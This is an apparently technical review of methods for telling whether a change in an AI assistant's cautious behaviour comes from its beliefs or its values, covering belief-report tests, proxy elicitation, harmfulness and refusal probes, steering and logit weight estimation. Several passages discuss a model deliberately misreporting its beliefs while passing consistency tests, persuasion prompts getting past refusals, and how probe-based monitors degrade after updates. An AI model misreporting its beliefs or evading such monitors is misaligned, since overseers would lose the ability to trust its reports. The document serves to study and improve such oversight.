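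All 16 pairs of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the patient's true condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks, along with the other results.

| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Tasks with strict monotonicity | Spread of repeated answers | Difference between wordings |
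|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The gaps were small for the stronger models, and the margin of error included zero for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The task mattered as much as the model. Adding the action reduced the error by 16% on heart disease but by only 2% on fever. The monotonicity results were better. Nine of the 16 pairs were strictly monotone, six were compatible with choices that stay level or rise, and only Llama-4 Scout on fever violated the condition.

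Sufficiency can fail even when the model isn't hiding anything. If the assistant rounds its reports, for example, it might report 0.05 both for walls it treats as a 0.04 risk and for walls it treats as a 0.06 risk. Its choices would then predict leaks better than its reports do. Random variation in the reports has the same effect. Correcting the reports for over- or underconfidence did not fix the failures, and the measured dependence grew in 15 of the 16 pairs. The correction merges neighboring reports into steps, so it may have discarded some of their information.

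The framework also draws part of the line between beliefs and values by convention. Yamin and colleagues let utility depend on the action and the true state but not on the description of the case. If it could depend on the description, any behavior would fit the framework, since an agent could prefer whatever it did in each case. Suppose training has taught the assistant a rule of conduct, to demand a warning whenever a request mentions ducts. If ducts do predict leaks, the framework treats this caution as part of the assistant's belief because no observer could distinguish the two, though a developer might reasonably call it a value.

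### What a pass leaves open

Yamin and colleagues prove that when the utilities are unknown, no test based on reports, actions and outcomes can go beyond checking sufficiency and monotonicity. If a model passes both checks, some nearly rational agent that sincerely held the reported beliefs would have behaved the same way. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the reports than to proving them, and warn that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

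A model can pass both tests while understating every risk. Suppose the later version believes that the risk is 0.08 but reports 0.03, and understates all its other probabilities just as consistently. Riskier cases still get higher reports, and each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so the model passes. The developer sees an unchanged report of 0.03 alongside more protective choices, and concludes that the value weight has risen. A habit of understating risk picked up in training would have the same effect, even without any intent to deceive. Passing the tests shows that the reports are complete and in the right order, but separating p from k also requires them to be on the right scale.

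Comparing a model's reported probabilities with real frequencies doesn't show whether the reports match its beliefs either, because a model can sincerely believe something false. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of a chess variant with hidden information, separates whether a model's reported probabilities are accurate from whether the model acts in line with them. A model can act consistently with reports that are badly wrong, or act against accurate ones. The fit between report and action matters more for explaining a change in behavior, since a mistaken belief about ducts makes the assistant just as cautious as a correct one.

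Breaking the probability into parts gives another check. The probability that a neighbor falls ill should equal

P(ducts shared) × P(ill if shared) + P(ducts not shared) × P(ill if not shared)

Suppose the later version reports a 0.50 chance that the ducts are shared, a 0.15 risk of illness if they are, and a 0.01 risk if they aren't. Its total risk should then be 0.50 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.08. If the earlier version reports the same two risks but only a 0.14 chance of shared ducts, its total should be about 0.03. The developer can then see that the belief about the ducts changed, and look for the source of the change. But Yamin and colleagues found that language models often violate the law of total probability. The models' errors were typically well above those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily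 do well on this one. A mismatch between the parts and the total is therefore weak evidence of misreporting.

### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder treat every answer a model gives, including its reported probability, as noisy evidence of an unobserved belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney-disease screening, Werewolf and survey experiments). One question asked for a probability, and two asked for multiple-choice judgments of likelihood. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance. The other 12 specified a probability threshold, how bad one possible error was relative to the other, or the terms of a bet, each at four levels.

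They then looked for a single number z for each case, between 0 and 1, that would account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, the fitted relationship is

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z)

with separate values of α and β for each kind of decision and β always positive. The model acts half the time when the log-odds of z equal −α/β, which gives its actual threshold for that decision.

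To test whether z can be called a belief, Smolin and Wilder inferred it from a model's likelihood judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood judgments. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They stayed accurate for domains and framings not used in the fitting. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

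Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions, which suggests that differences between cases in these tasks are mostly differences in belief. This does not rule out a value weight, because the weight given to errors could be the same for every patient within a given kind of decision, in which case α would absorb it.

A developer may not need all 16 questions. In the best models, a single request for a numerical probability recovered more than 90% of the full set's predictive performance, measured above chance. In weaker models, it recovered much less. Using the full set also reduces the noise that may have caused failures of sufficiency. When Smolin and Wilder tested whether decisions still carried information about the true outcome once z was known, the remaining link in highly capable models was below 5% on their relative measure. The clinical study used different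 models and a different measure, so the two results can't be compared directly, but they are consistent with part of the earlier failure coming from reliance on one noisy report.

The fit takes the scale of z from the numerical reports, so if a version under-reports every probability, its z will also be too low. The decisions with stated thresholds can partly check for this. Suppose a developer tells the assistant to insist on a warning if the probability of illness is at least 10%. The instruction replaces the assistant's own value weight, so an assistant that follows it and reports its beliefs accurately should start insisting when its reported probability reaches about 0.10. If it starts at 0.05, either its reports are too low or it isn't following the instruction.

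Smolin and Wilder compared instructed and actual thresholds in this way at 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds depended on how the prompt presented the decision. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an action with the same payoffs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. For these models, a reported 0.08 indicates a higher risk than a reported 0.03, but not reliably how many times higher. A close match between reports and instructed thresholds is better evidence of what a model believes, although a model that was misreporting on purpose could use the false figure in both its reports and its decisions.

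**Beliefs that form during reasoning.** Many models reason in text before they answer, and the reasoning differs from run to run. Smolin and Wilder measured how much these differences affect the probabilities that Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 report. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five separate stretches of reasoning about the unknown fact, then five probability reports from the end of each stretch. Differences between the stretches accounted for about half the variation in reports on the same case.

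A developer who samples many final answers after one stretch of reasoning will overestimate how precise their average is, because the answers all depend on the same reasoning. If differences in reasoning account for half the variance in answers, 25 answers from one stretch carry less information than two answers that each follow fresh reasoning. Five answers from each of five stretches carry about as much as eight such answers.

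This finding also complicates the advice to ask about beliefs in a separate conversation. Doing so measures what a version of the model tends to believe, which is what the developer needs to compare versions. But when the model refused the tenant, its reasoning in that run may have led it to an unusually high estimate of the risk. To explain a single refusal, the developer can copy the conversation after the reasoning and before the decision, then ask for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other. Smolin and Wilder found that answers from the same stretch of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers from different stretches, sometimes by a wide margin.

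### When actions don't follow the reports

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion about seven older models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each model's confidence with its behavior in three settings and found what they call an action-belief gap in all three.

In the betting experiment, the models estimated the probabilities of future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they saw the market's odds and bet up to $100, with instructions to maximize a given utility function. Every model bet in line with its own estimate at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates in most cases. Most models could do the betting task itself. When the event was a fair coin toss, all but Gemma 2 9B picked the right side every time.

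A less damaging explanation for part of this gap is that the model may have bet on a new estimate. The betting prompt included the market's odds, and the model was told to form its own estimate before betting, while the earlier question gave no odds. The bets were stable. Their directions under the two utility functions had a correlation of about 90%, which random betting would not produce. A developer can make a new estimate less likely by including in the probability question every fact in the tenant's request.

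The other two experiments gave milder results. In one, models could use a search tool if they were unsure about a trivia question, and a consistent model would search more often when its confidence was low. Most did so to some extent, but Llama's token-based confidence and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relationship to how often they searched. In the other, a user told the models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fairly consistently defended the answers they were confident in and revised the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, they scored 0.84 and 0.88, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

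Pal and colleagues also compared three measures of confidence: a number the model states, the probabilities it gives the tokens for "true" and "false", and the share of 100 sampled answers that agree with its main one. Averaged over the experiments, sampling matched behavior best (0.61), followed by token probabilities (0.47) and stated numbers (0.36). These averages are hard to compare because sampling was used only for the user challenges and stated numbers only for the other two experiments. In the one direct comparison, on user challenges to three open models, sampling scored 0.61 and token probabilities about 0.41. Sampling doesn't transfer easily to the tenant's case, because it measures how often the model repeats an answer, and a model that always answers "unlikely" may still think the risk is 8%.

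Models that performed better on a task also tended to act more consistently with their confidence, with an average correlation of 0.51. Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, correlated only weakly with consistency, at 0.17 on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept answering when heavy penalties for errors made it better to abstain. If the tenant's assistant is like this, the rise in its reported risk from 0.03 to 0.08 could be unrelated to its new caution. The developer has to show, for each version, that higher reported risks go with more protective choices.

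Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap and think both are probably right. The methods of asking may fail to capture the belief that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed belief to capture. Smolin and Wilder give some reason to think that the problem shrinks as models improve, since a single inferred belief predicted their strongest models' answers well. But their test was also easier, because they let each kind of decision have its own threshold, so a model that was reluctant to bet could still count as coherent. Pal and colleagues specified the utility function and counted any bet on the wrong side as inconsistent. The easier test is appropriate for the tenant's assistant, whose value weight is unknown. Neither study had models weigh a user's wishes against a third party's safety, where a model may have more reason to report a risk that suits its decision.

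### Asking about an event without a stake

Economists have a way to recover an agent's belief about an event the agent cares about by asking about a different event. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose paralyzed husband may recover. She values money more if he recovers, so her bets, like the surgeon's, don't reveal her belief. The husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he took, so the treatment can serve as a proxy, an event about which ordinary methods can elicit her beliefs.

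She answers two questions. If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 0.80. And if he stays paralyzed? She says 0.40. The overall chance that he had the drug is 0.50, so her probability of recovery, x, must satisfy

0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50

which gives x = 0.25. This figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. Her belief without the trial is her belief if he had the placebo, which works out as (0.25 × 0.20)/0.50 = 0.10. In the same example, her choices about insurance would have implied a 90% chance of recovery on the usual assumption that money is worth the same to her either way. Combined with the belief of 0.10, those choices imply that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

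For the tenant's assistant, the proxy could be the material of the wall. Suppose half the walls in the building are plasterboard and half are brick, and this wall's material is unknown. The developer asks for the probability that it is plasterboard if an unwarned neighbor falls ill, and again if no neighbor does. If the later version answers 0.96 and 0.46, its belief that a neighbor will fall ill is (0.50 − 0.46)/(0.96 − 0.46) = 0.08. This method doesn't require asking about the risk directly. A direct question may not detect that a version has merely learned to sound more worried about neighbors, but this method should, because that version's direct reports will have risen while its answers about walls stay the same.

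Tsakas sets four conditions, and each asks something of the model:

- Once it is known whether a neighbor fell ill, the assistant must not care what the wall was made of. This could fail if it considers itself more to blame for helping when the wall was thin.
- Introducing the proxy must leave a way to recover the original belief. If the assistant had assumed that the wall was brick, telling it that half the walls are plasterboard changes the belief that the developer wanted to measure.
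- The assistant must accept that the chance of plasterboard is 50%.
- Its two answers must differ, because a wall material unrelated to illness carries no information about it.

A researcher can verify only the last of these from the assistant's choices, and only if the assistant has no stake in the wall. The researcher has to judge whether the others hold, though data can sometimes refute them. Tsakas argues that they are easier to defend than the assumption that the agent has no stake in the harm, and that a researcher can usually find a suitable proxy.

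The arithmetic also assumes that the model's probabilities obey the law that Yamin and colleagues found models breaking. If a small error leads the assistant to answer 0.47 instead of 0.46 to the question about healthy neighbors, the inferred risk drops from 0.08 to about 0.06. An earlier version with a belief of 0.03 would answer about 0.486, so the only difference between the versions would be less than three percentage points in this one answer. Using a rarer proxy that is more closely tied to the illness would make the estimate less sensitive to such errors.

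Tsakas also relies on rewards to make the answers about the proxy honest, and these rewards are no more credible to a language model here than elsewhere. But a developer could use choices instead of reports. Suppose a neighbor has fallen ill and the assistant has time to request only one repair quote for the tenant, either for sealing plasterboard or for repointing brick. Each quote is useful only if the wall is made of that material. By varying how much each would save the tenant, the developer can find the point at which the assistant switches, and infer the probability it assigns to plasterboard. Repeating the choice in a case where nobody fell ill gives the probability it assigns without the illness. The weight the assistant gives the tenant's savings applies equally to both quotes, so it cancels out, unless the assistant gives those savings no weight at all once a neighbor is ill.

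## Looking inside the model for a separate harm judgment

A model's reports and choices are outputs of its computation, but a developer with access to the network can also examine the computation itself. If the assistant represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its tendency to refuse, the developer can compare both representations across the two versions of the assistant and see which one changed.

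### Directions and steering

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers treat this list as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and look for directions along which a concept such as harmfulness increases.

The usual method compares two sets of prompts. A researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model, records the activations at the same layer and token position, and computes

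v = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts), rescaled to length 1

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which average (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (2, 1) has a reading along v of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The reading is −0.2 for the average harmless prompt and 4.8 for the average harmful one. A linear probe is a classifier that uses such a weighted sum.

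Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. Adding 2 × v raises the request's reading from 2.0 to 4.0 without changing the prompt. If the model then answers differently, the direction affects its answers. A reading alone can't show this, because it might reflect information that the model never uses.

### Where harmfulness and refusal separate

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Models refused far fewer harmful instructions when the formatting tokens were missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

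Zhao and colleagues tested what each position represents by examining the models' mistakes, which were harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these cases grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model had accepted or refused it. So a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

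Comparing the groups at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. But steering along either direction made Qwen2, Llama2 and Llama3 refuse harmless instructions, so the refusals were not evidence that the two directions have different effects.

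Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after the instruction: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The correct answer for a harmful request is "Certainly", which usually signals acceptance, and the correct answer for a harmless one is "No", which usually signals refusal. Their slides show how steering affects two examples.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
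|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Added: Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtracted: No | No |

The cake example is good evidence about the harmfulness direction, because adding that direction would have favored "No" if it merely triggered refusals. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for the cake as a sign that the model's judgment stayed the same. But the bomb example shows that refusal steering produces "No" even when that is the wrong answer, so the cake would have got a "No" whether or not the judgment had changed. In a forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the team accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words of refusal.

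The harm signal can also be present when the model complies. A classifier built on Qwen2's own harmfulness activations correctly identified 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests, identified 17.8%.

The two directions separate more cleanly in some models and layers than in others. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extracted both from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B they were most alike around layer 12 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B the cosine similarity between them stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Across five model families, each measured at its most suitable layers, the directions in the prompt were most cleanly separated in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen.

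Chua and colleagues also found harmfulness and refusal directions in the first 32 tokens of the response, and concluded that the two directions separate in all five families. In Qwen, though, the cosine similarity between them at layer 27 was 0.69, so they were only about 46° apart. A developer should measure the separation in both versions of the assistant before relying on it.

### Comparing the two versions

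If the developer could read harmfulness and refusal perfectly in both versions of the tenant's assistant, different causes should produce different patterns. The last column uses the cabin where only the tenant sleeps next door to the gas.

| What changed | Harm reading, flat | Refusal reading, flat | Refusal reading, cabin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the gas | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| View of how severe gas poisoning is | Higher | Higher | Higher |
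| Weight on third parties | Same | Higher | Same |
| General habit of refusing | Same | Higher | Higher |

If a model refuses more but its internal harm reading hasn't changed, that therefore counts against the belief explanation. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to accept harmful instructions. The models stopped refusing, but their internal harm signal stayed largely the same.

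*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that a model's answer opened with a refusal from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. It also turned the harmfulness direction by an average of 54.4°.

The two findings may be compatible, because a direction can turn without the model losing the distinction it represents. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to successors trained from those models. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes separated the prompts about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, started around 0.9 and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.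 When the successor was a reasoning model, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts. Rotation alone is therefore poor evidence that how a model judges harm has changed, although 54° is well above the rotations Tsatsos measured.

A stable AUC doesn't make the readings comparable, however, because it depends only on how the prompts rank, and the developer wants to know whether the reading for one request has gone up. At a fixed threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. In the reasoning models trained from the same bases, they flagged 38% to 68% of those prompts. Someone comparing raw readings would conclude that the reasoning models represented the prompts as more harmful, but the whole scale may have shifted.

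One remedy is to place the request between reference prompts in each version:

relative position = (reading − harmless average) / (harmful average − harmless average)

In the two-number example, this is (2.0 + 0.2) / (4.8 + 0.2) = 0.44. If the later version's averages are 1.0 and 7.0 and the request's raw reading is 3.64, its relative position is still 0.44, although the raw reading has nearly doubled. With this correction, a version whose harm judgments had risen for every request, including the reference prompts, would also look unchanged.

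The developer also has to decide whether to reuse the old direction or extract a new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them and tested them again after routine updates. Fine-tuning lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Storing the weights at lower precision did so in under 4%. Across all updates, AUC fell by that much in 35.9% of tests for harmfulness probes and 7.9% for "refusal-compliance" probes.

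If the old harmfulness direction fails in the later version but the old refusal direction still works, the developer may see the harm reading stay flat and the refusal reading rise, even though the model's belief in harm has risen. Duan's comparison only suggests this danger, because the refusal-compliance probes learned to recognize prompts that a model should refuse, not prompts that it did refuse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers more direct evidence that refusal directions last. It steered several differently trained versions of a model with a refusal direction from an earlier checkpoint, and concluded that all but one of the training methods had largely preserved that direction.

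If a harmfulness direction works less well after a model is updated, extracting a new one usually fixes the problem. When Duan retrained the probes on the updated models, they regained most of their lost performance, so the information had survived in a different direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 8 to 10 AUC points, on a scale of 100, after refusal training. Describing each prompt by its relation to a set of reference prompts reduced the loss.

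Two releases of a chat assistant should be easier to compare than a base model and an assistant built on it. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, tracked harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The largest single shift came between the base model and the first version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The directions stayed similar from that version to the final release.

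### Harmfulness is not a probability of harm

Even a harmfulness direction that works equally well in both versions may not measure p. Prompts about bombs differ from prompts about cakes in how likely harm is, but also in how severe it would be, whether the act is legal and what the user seems to intend. Zhao and colleagues asked their models only whether a request *could* cause harm. The right answer is "Certainly" whether the gas risk is 0.03 or 0.08, so the harm reading might not change when the belief does.

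A reading may also reflect the wording of the request. Maruyama and Pace found that their directions separated harmful from harmless prompts very well even at the start of training, when the network had learned nothing, because the two sets of prompts used different words. When alarming words appeared in both sets, the probes that Tsatsos trained clearly outperformed a classifier given only the text, but on an independent set of prompts that advantage shrank to as little as 0.03 AUC. This is a serious problem for the comparison between versions, because the tenant's words are the same in both. A probe that mostly responds to "gas" and "fumigate" will give the same harm reading for both versions even if the belief has changed.

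Harm also has no single direction. In Olmo, the directions for violence and non-violent crime were close to the general harm direction, but the direction for privacy violations was far from it. A direction extracted from requests for bombs may therefore fail to detect carelessness toward neighbors. Pairs of fumigation requests that differ in whether the building is detached or shared would give a more relevant direction.

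The timing of the harm reading also matters. Zhao and colleagues take it before the model has written anything. If the later version works out in its reasoning that the flats share ducts, a reading at the end of the tenant's request would miss that belief. Chua and colleagues found that a model can represent its own response as harmful after failing to represent the request that way. But Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that a forecasting model stated nearly the same confidence with its reasoning as without it, with a correlation of 0.90 on the main test questions. Because a model's judgment may or may not change after it reads the request, the developer needs readings from both the request and the reasoning.

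**Probes for probabilities.** Sarfati and colleagues came closer to reading a probability by training a probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model to predict whether the model's forecast would turn out right. The probe's estimates missed the actual success rate by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. When they removed a news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the model's stated probability in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability but not the written reasoning, and the probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of them.

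A probe like this could detect a changed belief that the assistant's reasoning doesn't mention. But it estimates whether a forecast is correct, not what probability the model assigns to an event. It also learns from real outcomes, so it may combine clues in the activations that the model never combines. The same limits apply to the "unsafe probability" in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which comes from a classifier trained on records of agents' actions labeled safe or unsafe. If that number rises from 0.03 to 0.08, the classifier now rates the actions as more likely to be unsafe, but the assistant's own estimate of the risk to the neighbors may not have risen.

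### Refusal is not a weight

The refusal reading has a similar limitation, because a refusal direction captures a tendency to refuse, while the value weight k is a rate of exchange. A higher k would produce more refusal with an unchanged harm reading, but so would a general habit of refusing or a lower value placed on the user's convenience. The cabin request can expose a general habit, but it can't distinguish a higher k from a lower value on convenience, because an assistant that cares less about the tenant's afternoon will also be quicker to insist on precautions there.

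The tenant's assistant may not refuse in the way the refusal direction measures. Researchers extract refusal directions from cases where a model declines, typically with "Sorry, I cannot". An assistant that replies "Certainly, once you've told the neighbors" protects the neighbors while appearing to accept the request. Its refusal reading could therefore stay the same even though its switching probability has fallen.

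Steering doesn't show whether a harm reading is the belief behind the assistant's actions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models while the models answered questionnaires about risk and while they played card and balloon games with simulated losses. Steering along directions based on descriptions of risk-takers or personality types clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but it didn't clearly change how the models played in any of 40 tests. Steering along directions based on the models' own choices changed how they played in all 16 tests but had little effect on their answers.

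The model's answer to "Could this user prompt cause harm?" is also a kind of self-report, so a direction that changes the answer might not affect what the model does. The harmfulness direction does affect behavior, since steering along it also produces refusals. But when Maruyama and Pace steered Olmo toward harmlessness, refusals fell only modestly from a baseline of about 31%, which suggests that harmfulness is only one of the reasons the model refuses.

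A direction that steers a model successfully may not be the best one for detecting a concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A developer may therefore need one direction to measure the harm judgment and another to test its effects.

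Before treating an unchanged harm reading as evidence, the developer can check whether the reading responds to beliefs at all. The developer could write two copies of the tenant's request, one saying that an inspector found that the flats share ducts and the other saying that an inspector found that they don't. The copies would be worded almost identically but describe very different risks to the neighbors. If the reading is the same for both, it can't detect a change in p, so an unchanged reading between model versions is no evidence against a changed belief.

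## Estimating the weights once beliefs are measured

A reported probability for each request replaces the unknown p in the rule p × k × H > B. If the developer can trust the reports, they can use the assistant's choices to estimate the value weight k alone, rather than having to infer both the belief and the weight from those choices. The usual tool is the logit model, which economists use to infer from people's choices how they trade one good against another.

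### From choices to weights

The developer starts by writing down what each option is worth to the assistant. Insisting on a warning counts as zero. Helping as asked is worth

b × B − h × (p × H)

The scenario fixes the benefit B and the severity H, and this version of the assistant reported the probability p for this request. The coefficients b on user benefit and h on expected harm are unknown.

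The same version can answer the same request differently, so the logit model adds a random amount to the value of each option and assumes that the assistant picks the higher total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with one long tail, then

probability of protecting = 1 / (1 + exp(b × B − h × p × H))

This is the noise formula used earlier for the tenant's assistant, with b = 1/s and h = k/s.

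A program then looks for the values of b and h that make the observed choices most likely. Suppose B = 1 and H = 20, and the assistant helped when it put the gas risk at 0.05 but protected at 0.10 and 0.15. If h = 2 and b = 4, those three choices have probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.88, which multiply to 0.39. If h = 1 and b = 4, the product is only 0.03, so the choices are about 13 times more likely under the first pair. With real data, the program compares pairs this way over hundreds or thousands of answers until it can't find one with a higher product.

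The value weight is h/b. Here it is 2/4 = 0.5, so a unit of the neighbors' safety counts half as much as a unit of the user's wishes. The switching probability is then 1/(0.5 × 20) = 0.10. If the reported beliefs were accurate, 100 independent answers at each of the three risk levels would give k with a standard error of about 4%.

The benefit to the user, B, should also vary across requests. If B is always the same, b × B is a constant, and a general reluctance to help changes that same constant. A version that had become more reluctant overall would then appear to give the user's wishes less weight. If B varies, the developer can add a separate term for reluctance and estimate all three numbers.

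### Noise mistaken for weight

Suppose the coefficients on expected harm and user benefit go from 2 and 4 in the earlier version to 3 and 6 in the later one. Both have risen by half, so their ratio is still 0.5 and the switching probability is still 0.10. The later version makes the same trade-off with less noise. A developer who looked only at the harm coefficient would wrongly conclude that the assistant now cares 50% more about the neighbors. The table compares the share of answers that protect the neighbors in the later version with the share in a version whose weight on harm did rise, to 3/4 = 0.75.

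| Reported gas risk | Earlier version (2 and 4) | Less noise (3 and 6) | Higher weight on harm (3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 88% | 95% | 99% |

Less noise pushes the rates away from 50% in both directions, while a higher weight raises all of them. A developer who tested only risky requests would see protection rise from 88% to 95% and could easily mistake this for a change in values. The test therefore needs requests on both sides of the switching probability.

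Only the ratio of the coefficients is informative, because nobody can observe the size of the noise. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, shows that the data fix only the product of each weight and a scale that depends on the noise. Coefficients of 2 and 4 could come from weights of 1 and 2 with s = 0.5, or from weights of 10 and 20 with s = 5. For the same reason, *logitr* warns against comparing raw coefficients across datasets, but ratios such as willingness to pay can be compared. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses such a ratio to express in Hong Kong dollars what a feature is worth to a model.

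The analyst has to fix one number by convention. Most fix the noise, but *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) describes an equivalent method that fixes one coefficient and estimates the noise. The trade-off rule uses this method and gives user benefit a coefficient of 1. On that scale, the earlier version has k = 0.5 and s = 0.25, and the later one has k = 0.5 and s = 0.17, so the developer can see directly that only s changed.

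Changing the temperature setting alone can shift the coefficients from 2 and 4 to 3 and 6. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must answer with a single token, its choices follow the logit formula exactly. The software divides the token scores by the temperature, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67 multiplies both coefficients by 1.5 without changing the model.

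*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measured this effect with a "sensitivity" parameter that falls as choices become noisier. When GPT-4o chose between gambles, its estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. Its sensitivity also fell with temperature when it chose which insurance claims to investigate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sensitivity showed no clear trend on either task, though the insurance experiment could not have reliably detected a slope as large as GPT-4o's.

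Some noise remains in the fit even at temperature 0, because the noise term also covers factors the analyst left out of the formula, commonly wording and layout. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models often favored one of two identical portfolios because of its label or position, so the developer should average over both orders of the options.

Too little noise causes a different problem. If a version always helps at a reported risk of 0.05 and always protects at 0.10, larger coefficients always fit better, so the program can't find a best pair. The developer learns only that the switching probability lies between 0.05 and 0.10, and has to test more risks in that range to narrow it down.

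### Costs implied by medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues fitted a logit model to the same four diagnosis tasks and four models as in the tests of reported beliefs. Each model again gave its probability and its action (diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer) in separate conversations. With F as the cost of a false alarm, M as the cost of a miss and D as the cost of deferral, the expected costs are:

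- F × (1 − p) for diagnosing the condition
- M × p for ruling it out
- D for deferring

For example, if F = 1, M = 4 and D = 0.5, the action with the lowest expected loss is to rule the condition out when p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. As with the tenant's assistant, the choices identify only ratios, here M/F and D/F.

For the tenant's assistant, a needless warning is a false alarm, a poisoned neighbor is a miss, and asking for the ventilation plan before deciding is a deferral. The loss from a miss is its severity H times the weight k. If this loss doubled between versions, the later version might consider gas poisoning twice as bad, or it might give the neighbors' safety twice the weight. Measuring beliefs separates p from k × H, but it doesn't separate k from H.

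Yamin and colleagues also asked each model for the relative costs of the three results, once for the task in general and once for each patient. All the models put the cost of a miss higher than their decisions implied, and GPT-5 did the same for deferral at both reasoning levels. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often can't describe the costs reflected in their decisions. But the prompt asked what the costs *should* be, so a model could answer sincerely and still act on different costs, as people do.

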